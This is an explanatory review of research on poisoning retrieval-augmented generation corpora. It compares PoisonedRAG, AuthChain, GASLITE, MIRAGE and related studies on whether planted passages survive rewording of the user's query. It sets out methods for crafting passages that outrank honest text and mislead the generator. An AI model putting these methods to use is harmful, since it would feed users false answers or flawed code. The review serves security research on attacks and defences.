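# Poisoning retrieval when the attacker cannot predict the user's exact query wording

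## How a planted passage enters an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to write text of its own. The system first searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, for texts relevant to the question, then gives them to the model along with the question. This lets the model answer questions about things its training didn't cover, such as last week's news or a company's internal rules. According to *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, an engineering post by the AI developer Anthropic, a corpus under 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 500 pages, doesn't need the search because it can go into the model's input whole. With a larger corpus, the system has to select texts, and the answer depends on which ones it selects.

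An attacker can exploit that dependence by adding a false passage to the corpus and trying to get it among the texts that the model will read. The attacker might edit a public encyclopedia, put up a web page or slip a file into a company's document store. This requires no access to the model and does not alter the user's question. Researchers call the attack corpus poisoning or knowledge poisoning, and the added text is a planted passage.

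### One question, from typing to answer

Suppose a town council runs a help assistant that searches its web pages, and a resident types, "What time does Marrow Hill library close on Saturdays?" The council's opening hours page has the right answer, four o'clock.

Before the resident types anything, the system has already cut each page into chunks, short pieces that it searches and retrieves separately. Anthropic says chunks are usually no more than a few hundred tokens. OpenAI's *file search*, a tool that developers build into their own products, defaults to 800-token chunks, according to its documentation. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 400 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the edge of one usually appears whole in the next. Because the system ranks chunks rather than documents, a planted passage of a few sentences competes on equal terms with the council's carefully written pages.

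The retriever ranks the chunks. It can do this by counting shared words, usually with a formula called BM25, which adds up a score over the words of the query. A word that few chunks contain counts for much more than a common one, so "Marrow" weighs heavily and "the" hardly at all. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and the formula corrects for length so that a long chunk does not win merely by containing more words. BM25 is good at matching exact strings. Anthropic gives the example of a search for "Error code TS-999", where a method based on meaning may find pages about error codes in general and miss the one about that code.

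The retriever can also compare texts by approximate meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The system stores an embedding for every chunk, computes another for the query, and measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the lengths of the two embeddings when treated as arrows. A value of 1 means exactly the same direction. OpenAI's guide to its Retrieval API gives the example query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the query, although they share no words. A sentence about eating a moon cake has a word overlap of 40% and a similarity of 0.28.

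Many products merge a word-based ranking and an embedding-based ranking into one. Some then pass the top candidates through a reranker, another model that scores each candidate against the query. The system may also rewrite the user's text, so the query, meaning the exact text that reaches the retriever, is not always what the user typed. For example, OpenAI's guide describes an optional setting that turns "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" into "primary office building height".

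Finally, the system passes only the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k, to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. OpenAI's Retrieval API returns at most ten chunks by default. Anthropic tried 5, 10 and 20 and got the best results with 20. In the library example, the opening-hours chunk is in the top-k, and the generator writes "four o'clock".

### Two conditions

Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to answer "noon" and has managed to get a page with that claim into the corpus. The passage must rank in the top-k for the resident's query, and it must lead the generator to write "noon" even if the council's own page is also in the top-k. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. This has become the usual account of such attacks, and *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), a paper on tracing poisoned text,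 still uses it.

The retrieval condition is strictly necessary, since a text that the generator never receives cannot mislead it. The generation condition is looser. Zou and colleagues define it as requiring the generator to produce the attacker's answer when given only the planted passage. They expect a passage that works alone to be more likely to work alongside others. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but the number of other passages matters a good deal.

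The two conditions can conflict. A passage that only copies the question will rank very high but contain no false claim, while a persuasive false statement may rank too low to reach the generator. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one for retrieval and one carrying the false claim, and tested the parts separately. They planted five passages for each question, and the retriever passed five texts to the generator. The table gives, for three public question sets, the share of questions that received the attacker's answer and, after the slash, the average share of the five retrieved texts that were planted.

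| What the planted passages contained | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3% / 100% | 6% / 100% | 2% / 100% |
| The false claim only | 69% / 48% | 100% / 99% | 57% / 36% |
| Both parts | 97% / 96% | 99% / 100% | 91% / 89% |

Copies of the question filled every retrieval slot but changed almost none of the answers. The false claim alone matched the complete passage on HotpotQA and fell short by 28 and 34 points on the other two datasets, mostly because fewer of the passages reached the generator. A passage can therefore work well without containing the question, though these claims were written to answer that one question.

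### PoisonedRAG and its headline result

Zou and colleagues first posted *PoisonedRAG* in February 2024 and published it at USENIX Security in August 2025. In their threat model, the attacker picks a set of target questions and a wrong answer for each, and can add a few passages per question to the corpus, five by default. The attacker cannot read the corpus, and can neither inspect nor query the generator. The attacker can inspect the retriever's parameters in the white-box version, but can neither inspect nor query the retriever in the black-box version.

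Put formally, the attacker looks for a set of planted passages Γ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

Here M is the number of target questions, Qᵢ is one of them, Rᵢ is the answer the attacker wants for it, D is the clean corpus, and E(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ) is the top-k for Qᵢ once the planted passages Γ are in the corpus. The bracket is 1 when the generator gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of target questions that get the wrong answer the attacker chose. The attacker writes the passages for Qᵢ, the retriever searches for Qᵢ, and the generator answers Qᵢ, with no separate symbol for what a user types.

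The black-box version uses the target question itself, word for word, as the retrieval part of the passage, on the reasoning that no text resembles a question more than the question does. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the retriever, but each passage is tied to one exact wording. The white-box version starts from the same question and adjusts it until the retriever scores the passage higher.

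The experiments used 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three sets, with corpora of about 2.7 million texts (Natural Questions), 5.2 million (HotpotQA) and 8.8 million (MS-MARCO). Without an attack, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output. Checking the black-box results for five generators by hand changed the figures by at most five points. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the black-box attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Across eight generators it succeeded on between 88% and 99%, which the abstract rounds to 90%. On a corpus of 21 million chunks of Wikipedia, success was 94% or higher on all three sets. A large corpus gives little protection because a planted passage only has to outrank the few texts that answer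 the same question.

The number of places in the top-k matters much more. With five planted passages and five places, the attacker can fill all of them and leave the generator no honest text. In the longer preprint, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) report black-box results on Natural Questions by the number of planted texts among the five retrieved. One planted text gave 48% success, two gave 76%, three 84%, four 90% and five 100%. When they let the system retrieve 50 texts for HotpotQA, so that planted ones could make up at most a tenth, success was 41%, far below 99% but still substantial. The set-up also helped the attacker by instructing the generator to answer from the supplied texts and to admit that it did not know if they held no answer. All eight generators date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may weigh conflicting texts differently.

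Zou and colleagues put 1,000 questions that the attack did not target to the poisoned system. Black-box passages turned up in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. The researchers also attacked an agent, a language model that decides what to look up, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52%. An agent writes its own search phrases, so the retriever may never receive the target question in the form that the passages copy. That could explain part of the drop from the basic system, but the agent differs in other ways that the experiment does not separate. Zou and colleagues also reworded the target questions directly, as a possible defence, and judged that this did not stop the attack.

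### An assumption that later work inherited

A "black-box" attacker lacks knowledge of the system but may still know the user's question. Much of the work after *PoisonedRAG* restricts the attacker further in every respect except knowledge of the question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows only one planted text per query. *RefineRAG* (2026) has the attacker choose a question in advance and defines success for the case where a user asks that question. *ToxicRAG* (2026) gives the attacker one document per question and no information about the victim's retriever or generator, but it does provide the list of questions, and so describes its setting as black-box but "not ... knowledge-free". Defenders also assume that the attacker knows the question. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adopts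 the threat model of *PoisonedRAG*, in which the attacker selects target questions beforehand.

*MIRAGE* (2025) objects that attacks of this kind, including black-box PoisonedRAG, assume the attacker knows the exact text of the user's query. It proposes an attack that doesn't need this knowledge, so it has a reason to stress the contrast, but the formula above supports the objection for PoisonedRAG. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which classified work up to April 2026, found that 33 of 64 attack papers and 54 of 56 defence papers assume a fixed set of targets that the attacker knows beforehand. These counts are only a rough guide to how often papers assume the exact wording is known, because they cover attacks on privacy as well as poisoning, and because knowing which question people will ask is a weaker assumption than knowing how they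 will phrase it.

### Counting success

Studies report attack success using different measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose an attack is tested on 200 queries, and at least one planted passage reaches the top-k for 120 of them. The retrieval rate is 120/200, or 60%. If the generator gives the attacker's answer to 90 of those 120 queries, the success rate among queries with a planted passage in the top-k is 90/120, or 75%. The joint success rate is the product of these two rates, 45%, or 90 of the 200 queries.

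Attack success rate (ASR) can mean either of the last two numbers. Zou and colleagues divide by all target questions, so their ASR is effectively the joint success rate, except that it also counts any cases where the generator gives the attacker's answer without the planted passage. Other papers divide only by the queries for which a planted passage was retrieved. The choice matters most when the wording of the query changes. If new wording halves the retrieval rate in the example to 30% and the generator is still as easy to mislead, joint success drops to 22.5%, but ASR measured only on queries that retrieved a planted passage stays at 75% and doesn't reflect the drop.

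The retrieval rate can also mislead, because it counts a query in full whether one planted passage reaches the top-k or five do. New wording that pushed four of the five out of the top-k would leave the retrieval rate unchanged but, on the Natural Questions figures above, would cut success from 100% to about 48%. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking attacks by the headline ASR of different papers because targets, budgets and assumptions vary so much, and the denominator is another reason for caution.

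In the library example, the attacker has prepared for "What time does Marrow Hill library close on Saturdays?" The next resident types "Until when is the library in Marrow Hill open on a Saturday?" Both questions have the same correct answer, four o'clock, but no planted passage contains the second one. Whether the passages still reach the top-k, and whether the generator still answers "noon", depends on how much the attack relied on the exact wording.

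## Why a change of wording can keep a planted passage out of the results

The PoisonedRAG formula gives each target question a single text, Qᵢ. In practice many residents want to know when Marrow Hill library closes on Saturdays, and they don't all use the same words. Let Q(f) stand for the distribution of queries that people might type to learn a fact f. *MIRAGE* writes the attacker's aim over that distribution for one planted document. For a set Γ of planted passages, the attacker wants to make this quantity as large as possible:

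E over q ~ Q(f) of [ Ret(q, Γ) × Gen(q, Γ) ]

Ret is 1 if at least one planted passage reaches the top-k for the query q, and Gen is 1 if the generator then gives the attacker's answer. E is the average over queries, weighted by how often people type each one. The result is the joint success rate for one fact across all the ways of asking about it. If everyone typed the same words, this rate would reduce to the PoisonedRAG measure for one question.

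Suppose that 40 residents in 100 type "What time does Marrow Hill library close on Saturdays?", 35 type "Until when is the library in Marrow Hill open on a Saturday?" and 25 type "Marrow Hill library Saturday closing time". An attack that works only on the first wording scores 100% in a test that uses only that wording, but 40% by the formula above. A test that gave the three wordings equal weight would report 33%. Outsiders can't observe Q(f), so researchers approximate it with a sample of real queries or with questions that a language model writes, and those may not match the mix that users type.

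Rewording the query could affect either retrieval or generation. But a claim that the library "closes at noon" answers all three queries, so the generator will probably treat them similarly. The retriever compares texts with the query itself, so a change of wording affects retrieval first.

### What studies let the attacker know

How hard the attack is depends on how much of Q(f) the attacker can foresee. Studies make different assumptions about this, which the table shows for the library example.

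| What the attacker knows | In the library example | What the passages must cover |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | The full text of one resident's question | One text |
| Its meaning | People will ask when the library closes on Saturdays | Every paraphrase of one question |
| The topic | People will ask about the library | Questions with different answers, such as hours, fees and events |
| A source document | The council's opening-hours page | Whatever questions the page can answer, or those about one fact on it |
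| Nothing about the queries | People use the assistant | Anything |

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, use three levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker "knows all" of the target queries, "knows what" kind of queries people will type, or "knows (almost) nothing". They consider the middle level, which is the topic row, closest to real search-engine manipulation, where a promoter picks a subject but doesn't control users' phrasing. The attacker who knows almost nothing has no particular question in mind but still receives 25,000 real search queries, which is a much better position than having no idea how people search.

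In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish "query-based" attacks, which target one exact string, from "knowledge-based" attacks, which target a set of equivalent queries. They argue that attackers care about an event, and that different queries about that event are close together in embedding space. Their example pairs "Does Trump support abortion?" with "Will Trump overturn the abortion law if elected?" But these aren't paraphrases, since one could answer yes to the first and no to the second. The two queries share a topic but differ in meaning, and the arithmetic below shows that the difference between sharing a topic and sharing a meaning is large.

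*MIRAGE* compares 12 earlier attacks, counting variants separately. It classifies six as requiring the exact query, five as requiring knowledge of the topic, and one as requiring knowledge of the corpus but neither of these. The comparison has no category for an attacker who knows what a question means but not how users phrase it. *MIRAGE* claims to need no prior knowledge of queries, because its attacker starts from a source document and has a language model simulate the questions. This assumes less than most attacks do, but the attacker still chooses which fact to falsify and so knows what the relevant questions will mean.

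The quality of the attacker's sample of queries matters too. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), a study of search across text and images, distinguishes an attacker who has a few real user queries from one who has only substitutes from a public benchmark. Few evaluations test such limits. Only one of the 15 evaluation studies that Xu and colleagues collected centres on targets that the attacker doesn't know in advance.

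### The threshold and the margin

Let ε(q) be the similarity between a query q and the k-th most similar text in the clean corpus. Ben-Tov and Sharif use this value as the threshold, so a planted passage p reaches the top-k only if sim(q, p) is greater than ε(q). The difference, sim(q, p) − ε(q), is the passage's margin. An attacker who can't read the corpus can't compute the margin, and can only make the similarity as high as possible and hope it is enough.

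A new wording changes both the passage's similarity and the threshold, because the legitimate texts also match it better or worse than they matched the old one. The passage drops out only when its similarity falls by more than its original margin over the threshold plus any fall in the threshold. The figures below are invented to show this effect in a system with k = 5. Only a few pages in the sparse corpus mention the library's hours, while many in the full corpus do.

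| | Planted passage | Threshold, sparse corpus | Margin | Threshold, full corpus | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| New wording | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.82 | −0.02 |

The rewording lowers the passage's score by 0.10 in both corpora, but it pushes the passage out of the results only in the corpus with many competing passages on the topic. An attacker may therefore have less margin on a small council site that repeats the library's opening hours on every page than in a collection of millions of texts with only three about the library.

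The margin also depends on how many places the attacker wants. To put m planted passages into the top-k, the weakest of them must beat the (k − m + 1)-th best honest text. With k = 5, one passage has to beat the fifth-best honest text, but five passages must all beat the best one. A rewording will therefore often remove only some of the planted passages, a loss that the retrieval rate doesn't measure.

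The similarity threshold for reaching the top results varies a great deal between embedding models. Ben-Tov and Sharif took 50 search queries and planted one passage for each in the MS-MARCO corpus. Their baseline passage was a toxic statement unrelated to the query, either alone or followed by a copy of the query. Under E5, a widely used model, the statement alone had an average cosine similarity of 0.685 with the query and never reached the top ten. Under MiniLM, another popular model, adding the query raised the similarity to only 0.618, yet the passage reached the top ten for 33% of queries. E5 gives fairly high similarities even to random pairs of texts, so a score of 0.685 means little under that model. A similarity score is useful for predicting retrieval only when compared with the threshold for the same model and corpus.

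The similarity between two wordings of a query doesn't alone determine whether a planted passage stays in the results when one replaces the other. Suppose the passage has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the old wording, and the new wording has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the old. The passage's similarity to the new wording can then be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.99. If the passage and the new wording differ from the old wording in unrelated (orthogonal) directions, it is the product of the two similarities, about 0.77. Rewording can therefore move the query closer to the passage or further from it.

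### How well one passage can serve n queries

An attacker who doesn't know the wording can aim one passage at the middle of many possible queries. Let q₁ to qₙ be the embeddings of n queries and p the embedding of the passage, all scaled to length 1 so that cosine similarity is just the dot product. The average similarity between the passage and the queries is

(1/n) · Σᵢ (p · qᵢ) = p · c

where c is the average of the query embeddings, their centroid. Ben-Tov and Sharif arrive at this objective and conclude that the best passage points in the direction of the centroid. When it does, p · c equals the length of c, and this length depends only on how similar the queries are to each other. Squaring it gives

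|c|² = (1/n²) · ( Σᵢ qᵢ · qᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ qᵢ · qⱼ )

The first sum has n terms, each equal to 1. The second has n(n − 1) terms, and if r is the average cosine between two different queries, it adds up to n(n − 1)r. Hence

best average similarity = √( (1 + (n − 1)r) / n )

For ten paraphrases of one question with r = 0.85, the expression under the root is (1 + 9 × 0.85)/10 = 0.865, and the best average similarity is 0.93. For ten different questions on one topic with r = 0.30, the expression is (1 + 9 × 0.30)/10 = 0.37, and the best average similarity is 0.61. With a threshold of 0.70, the ideal passage's average similarity is well above the threshold for the paraphrases and below it for the different questions. The values of r and the threshold are illustrative and would differ for another retriever or corpus.

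| Queries sharing one passage | Best average, r = 0.85 | Best average, r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Very many | 0.92 | 0.55 |

As n grows, the best average falls towards √r. Most of the drop comes with the first few queries, and each further paraphrase lowers the average very little. An attacker who can cover ten paraphrases with one passage can in principle cover a thousand, provided that r stays at 0.85. For topic questions, though, one passage can average above 0.70 for at most three.

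Ben-Tov and Sharif's results give some support for setting r lower for topics than for paraphrases. For each test query on a topic, they found the most similar query in the attacker's sample, and compared these pairs with pairs of known paraphrases. The topic pairs were rarely as similar as the paraphrases, and only slightly more similar than random pairs of search queries.

### Where the formula misleads

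The formula gives the best possible direction, but a writer has to find text that makes the false claim and whose embedding points that way. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, searches for such text with full access to the retriever's parameters. On the five models that use cosine similarity, its passages for a single known query averaged between 0.83 and 0.97, where the ideal is 1.00. On whole topics, the attack achieved most of the success they calculated for ideal vectors, which may not match any text. But the optimised part of these passages is usually a string of disconnected words. Someone writing readable prose for an unknown retriever would probably fall further short of the ideal.

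The average similarity can be high even when the attack fails for one wording. Suppose nine of the ten paraphrases have a cosine of 0.90 with each other, and the tenth, perhaps full of slang, has 0.40 with each of the nine. Then r is 0.80 and the best average is 0.91. The passage at the centroid has a similarity of 0.95 with each of the nine but only 0.51 with the tenth, well under the illustrative threshold. If most users write like the tenth, the attack fails for most of them.

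The attacker wants to get as many queries as possible over their thresholds. Ben-Tov and Sharif use average similarity instead of that count because their attacker can't see the thresholds. This works reasonably well. As the optimisation raised the average on the attacker's sample, the passage also reached the top ten for more of the unseen queries on that topic. But optimising the average can still waste effort on queries that are already over their thresholds.

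The formula also doesn't apply to retrievers that rank by the plain dot product without scaling embeddings to length 1. In these retrievers, a long embedding scores higher than a short one pointing the same way, so in theory one passage with a long enough embedding could reach the top-k for every query with which it has a positive dot product. Ben-Tov and Sharif found such models easier to attack. One of them, Contriever, was exceptionally easy. Many earlier studies used it, and their results may make attacks look more tolerant of rewording than they are on other retrievers.

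BM25 matches words, so it has no centroid for an attacker to aim at, and synonyms add nothing to a passage's score. The first two library queries share "Marrow", "Hill" and "library", which are probably the rarest and most heavily weighted words in both, so a passage built for the first may keep most of its score on the second. If the resident writes "the branch on Mill Lane" instead, the passage loses that score, no matter how close the meaning is.

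Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how often planted passages are retrieved when they contain only some of a query's words. They planted five passages per query, each containing none, two, four or all of the query's content words, plus some unrelated text. Their hybrid retriever merged BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older method that derives embeddings from which words occur together. They tested 162 long queries from SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts. With two randomly chosen words, on average 20% of a query's content words, a planted passage reached the top ten in 39.5% of cases. With four words, or 40%, the rate rose to 89.5%.

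This suggests that a rewording can change more than half the content words and still leave the passage in the results, but the evidence is indirect. The corpus had 5,183 documents, so there may have been few strong competitors. Real paraphrases also don't keep words at random, because people tend to keep names and vary the verbs. Results from Sung and colleagues on a second collection, NFCorpus, look even more favourable to the attacker (85% with two words), but its queries have only 2.5 content words on average. In 58% of cases the two words were the whole query, so we can learn little from this result about attackers with incomplete knowledge.

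### One broad passage or several specific ones

An attacker who can plant several passages may aim them all at the centre of the expected queries or aim each at a different group of queries. In the topic example, one passage aimed at all ten questions has an average similarity to them of at most 0.61. Four passages, each aimed at two or three questions, can average at least 0.73, because r = 0.30 allows 0.73 for three questions and 0.81 for two. Grouping similar questions would raise the average further, because r within each group would then exceed 0.30.

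A passage covers the queries whose thresholds it beats, and the attacker wants a fixed number of passages that together cover as many queries as possible. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance efficiently. They instead use k-means, a standard algorithm that groups embeddings around centroids, and aim one passage at each group. In their simulations, this usually outperformed the alternatives. A method that picked passages one at a time, by how many thresholds each would beat, sometimes did slightly better with small numbers of passages, but it requires reading the corpus.

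Specific passages have a drawback at the next step. Suppose five passages each serve a different group of questions, and the system retrieves five texts. A query from one group may retrieve only the passage written for it, alongside four genuine texts. Five broad passages near the centre would reach fewer queries but could take all five places when they did. The PoisonedRAG preprint reports 48% success with one planted text among five and 100% with five. At those rates, the specific passages would succeed on 48% of queries even if every query retrieved one, and the broad passages would match that by reaching 48% of queries and filling the top five each time. This threshold is only approximate, because the figures come from one question set and from passages that copied the question.

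Retrieving more texts may further weaken the specific passages. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned texts, suggests that when 10 or 20 texts are retrieved and the number of planted ones stays at five, the additional honest texts may dilute or override the false claim. The paper measured detection at those depths but not the effect on the attack.

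The dilemma is much milder for paraphrases of one question. If each pair of wordings has a cosine similarity of about 0.85 and the threshold is 0.70, a passage close to one wording will usually clear the threshold for the others too. Five passages, each written for a different wording, would then all be retrieved for all five wordings. The dilemma returns if the corpus holds many correct texts and the threshold rises above 0.85, because each passage is then retrieved only for the wording it was written for.

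In tests by Sung and colleagues, planting more passages for the same wording pushed out correct evidence more than it raised the retrieval rate. They gave their hybrid retriever one, three or five passages, each containing the full query. On SciFact, a single passage already reached the top ten for every query, so adding more could not raise the retrieval rate. But the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell from 66.3% without an attack to 64.7% with one planted passage and 54.7% with five. On NFCorpus, planting five passages instead of one raised the retrieval rate only from 88.9% to 91.0%, while the share of queries with relevant evidence fell from 60.7% to 55.1%.

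## Tests that reword the question after the passages are written

How much an attack depends on the wording of a question has to be measured on a running system, because the margin by which a planted passage outscores the honest texts varies between corpora. The simplest test has a language model rephrase the target questions, then runs the system again with the same planted passages and everything else unchanged. The drop in success measures how much the attack depended on the original wording. Two teams tested their own attacks this way and found small losses. A third team re-ran four older attacks in a differently built system and reported much larger losses, even for an attack that its inventors had found to be barely affected.

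### Small losses in the inventors' own tests

Zou and colleagues reworded questions to test a defence in which the system rephrases every question before searching, so that passages built around the original might no longer match. In their example, "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" becomes "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?" Both the retriever and the generator used the reworded question, so the results apply equally to a user who typed that wording.

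GPT-4 wrote five paraphrases of each target question, giving 500 reworded queries per set of 100 questions. The scoring rule and other settings were the same as in the main experiments. Contriever retrieved five texts per query (k = 5) from the full corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, each target question had five planted passages, and PaLM 2 generated the answers.

| Question set | Attack version | Success, original | Success, reworded | Planted share of top five, original | Planted share, reworded |
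|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Black-box | 97% | 87% | 96% | 83% |
| Natural Questions | White-box | 97% | 93% | 100% | 94% |
| HotpotQA | Black-box | 99% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | White-box | 94% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | Black-box | 91% | 79% | 89% | 70% |
| MS-MARCO | White-box | 90% | 81% | 94% | 80% |

The black-box attack, which copies the target question word for word into every passage, lost between 6 and 12 points of attack success. On Natural Questions, the loss is roughly what the fall in retrieval would predict. Planted passages took an average of 4.2 of the top five places after the rewording, down from 4.8, and the PoisonedRAG preprint had measured 90% success with four planted texts in the top five. On MS-MARCO, the average fell from about 4.5 places to 3.5. That could mean that every query lost one or two planted passages, which would do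 the attack little harm, or that 30% of the queries lost all five, which would do much more. The first case seems closer, since 79% of the reworded MS-MARCO queries still produced the attacker's answer.

The HotpotQA result is harder to explain. The top five passages were all planted both before and after the rewording, yet success fell by 6 points for the black-box attack and 8 for the white-box one. Retrieval can't be the cause, so the generator must have responded differently to the same five false texts. Zou and colleagues suspect, in discussing another result, that a copy of the question inside the passage also helps to persuade the generator. If so, rewording the question would weaken that effect. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, since HotpotQA questions often require combining two facts and rephrasing them can easily drop a condition. The experiment doesn't separate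 these explanations.

The white-box attack lost less than the black-box attack on two of the three sets, even though it tunes each passage to the retriever's embedding of one exact question. The tuning may have given the passages a larger margin to begin with, so they could lose some similarity and still be retrieved. Contriever also ranks by the plain dot product here, so tuning may have raised the scores for other wordings by making the passage embeddings longer. Neither explanation has been tested.

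Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, repeated the experiment with an attack called AuthChain, which plants only one passage per question. The passage works the people, things and relationships named in the question into a continuous account that supports the false answer, without copying the question itself, and adds an invented endorsement by a recognised institution. Chang and colleagues used the same 300 questions as Zou and colleagues, the original corpora, Contriever and k = 5, and tested six generators. They also counted any response containing the attacker's answer as a success. Each cell gives the success rate before and after the rewording.

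| Generator | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90% → 89% | 74% → 72% | 74% → 74% |
| GPT-4 | 86% → 91% | 84% → 82% | 75% → 74% |
| GPT-4o | 88% → 91% | 84% → 81% | 81% → 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85% → 86% | 79% → 76% | 76% → 73% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86% → 88% | 85% → 79% | 81% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% → 87% | 83% → 81% | 80% → 76% |

Averaged over the six generators, attack success rose by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and fell by 3.0 on MS-MARCO and 2.3 on Natural Questions. With 100 questions and a success rate near 80%, sampling error is about four points, so the 5-point rise for GPT-4 on HotpotQA isn't good evidence that rewording helped the attack. The drops on the other two datasets are more consistent across generators, but all six answered the same questions with the same planted passages, so their results are not independent.

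A passage built from the question's names and relationships plausibly tolerates rewording better than one built from its exact wording, since a paraphrase usually keeps the names. But Chang and colleagues don't report who or what wrote the paraphrases, how many there were per question, or how often the passage was still retrieved. They also write that AuthChain beat the older attacks by a clear margin in this test, but their results table includes only AuthChain.

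The retrieval rates they do give, for the original wordings, are 98%, 91% and 94%. It is hard to judge tolerance to rewording from rates this high. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, give a clear example from programming assistants, which retrieve example code before writing their own. They define the attack by separating the task the attacker expects, such as downloading a log file, from the wording of the programmer's request. They planted 85 code snippets, each with a deliberate security flaw, among 12,053 harmless entries, and tested each with a request describing the snippet's function. All 85 ranked in the top three results. With the most susceptible of three generators, 79 of the 85 responses contained the flaw, so all six failures came from the generator. The 100% retrieval rate doesn't show by how much each snippet made the top three, and that margin determines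 whether it would still be retrieved if a programmer worded the request differently.

### A re-test with much larger losses

In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers usually overstate how well attacks work because they store each planted passage whole, although real systems cut documents into chunks, and assume that users will type the expected question. Hu and colleagues re-ran four older attacks against a system that cuts documents into 128-token chunks and gives the generator the top three, settings they chose by tuning for accuracy on a validation set. The retriever was bge-small, a compact embedding model, and the generators were Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each attack had one planted text per question, placed inside a longer, otherwise harmless document. By default, the questions came from a set about the Harry Potter novels.

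The four attacks were PoisonedRAG, AuthChain, PR-Attack and Joint-GCG. The last two use numerical optimisation to find text that the retriever ranks highly for a specific query and that also steers the generator to the chosen answer. AuthChain did best with the exact wordings, but it succeeded on only 54% of the Harry Potter questions with Llama 3 8B, compared with 76% to 85% in its inventors' test with the same generator. Hu and colleagues report that the existing methods suffered "an additional 40–50% drop" under paraphrasing. Their own attack, which they trained to withstand both rewording and chunking, lost 7%.

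The "40–50%" loss could mean percentage points or a share of the original success rate. If it means points, AuthChain's success rate would fall from 54% to between 4% and 14%. If it means a share, the rate would fall to between 27% and 32%. The 7% drop for the paper's own attack suggests points, because elsewhere in the paper rephrasing the questions as a defence lowered that attack's success from 88% to 81%, which is 7 points but 8% in relative terms. But the introduction describes the same paraphrase results as showing that slight rephrasing can cut effectiveness "by half", which suggests a share. So do the original success rates, since an attack that succeeds less than half the time can't lose 50 points. The paper doesn't settle which is meant, but its result conflicts with the test by AuthChain's inventors either way, because even the smallest loss in this range is about 22 points, compared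 with at most 3 points for Llama 3 8B in their test.

Hu and colleagues had an interest in showing that older attacks are fragile, and Chang and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own attack is robust. Neither paper describes its paraphrases in enough detail for a reader to compare the two sets.

### Why AuthChain looks robust in one paper and fragile in the other

The experiments differ in many ways at once.

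| Setting | Zou and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 each from three public sets | The same 300 | Harry Potter set by default |
| Retriever | Contriever | Contriever | bge-small |
| k | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Planted passages per question | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Treatment of planted text | Stored whole | Stored whole | Placed in a document, then cut into 128-token chunks |
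| Generator | PaLM 2 | Six, including Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B |
| Source of paraphrases | GPT-4, five per question | Not stated | Not stated |

The generator is the easiest of these to set aside, since both groups tested AuthChain on Llama 3 8B. The scoring rule probably matters little. Chang and colleagues count any response containing the attacker's answer as a success. Hu and colleagues describe success as the system giving the designated wrong answer, and they used the same matching rule when training their attack. Zou and colleagues checked this kind of matching by hand, which changed no figure by more than eight points across both versions of their attack.

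Both papers tested AuthChain with one planted passage, so the number of passages can't explain their disagreement about it, but it does explain much of the difference for PoisonedRAG. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question, and the black-box version still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time after the questions were reworded. When Chang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG with a single passage and the original questions, its average success across the six generators was 60% on HotpotQA, 45% on MS-MARCO and 56% on Natural Questions. A single-passage attack fails if that passage drops out of the top five results, which an attacker with five passages can still dominate after losing one or two.

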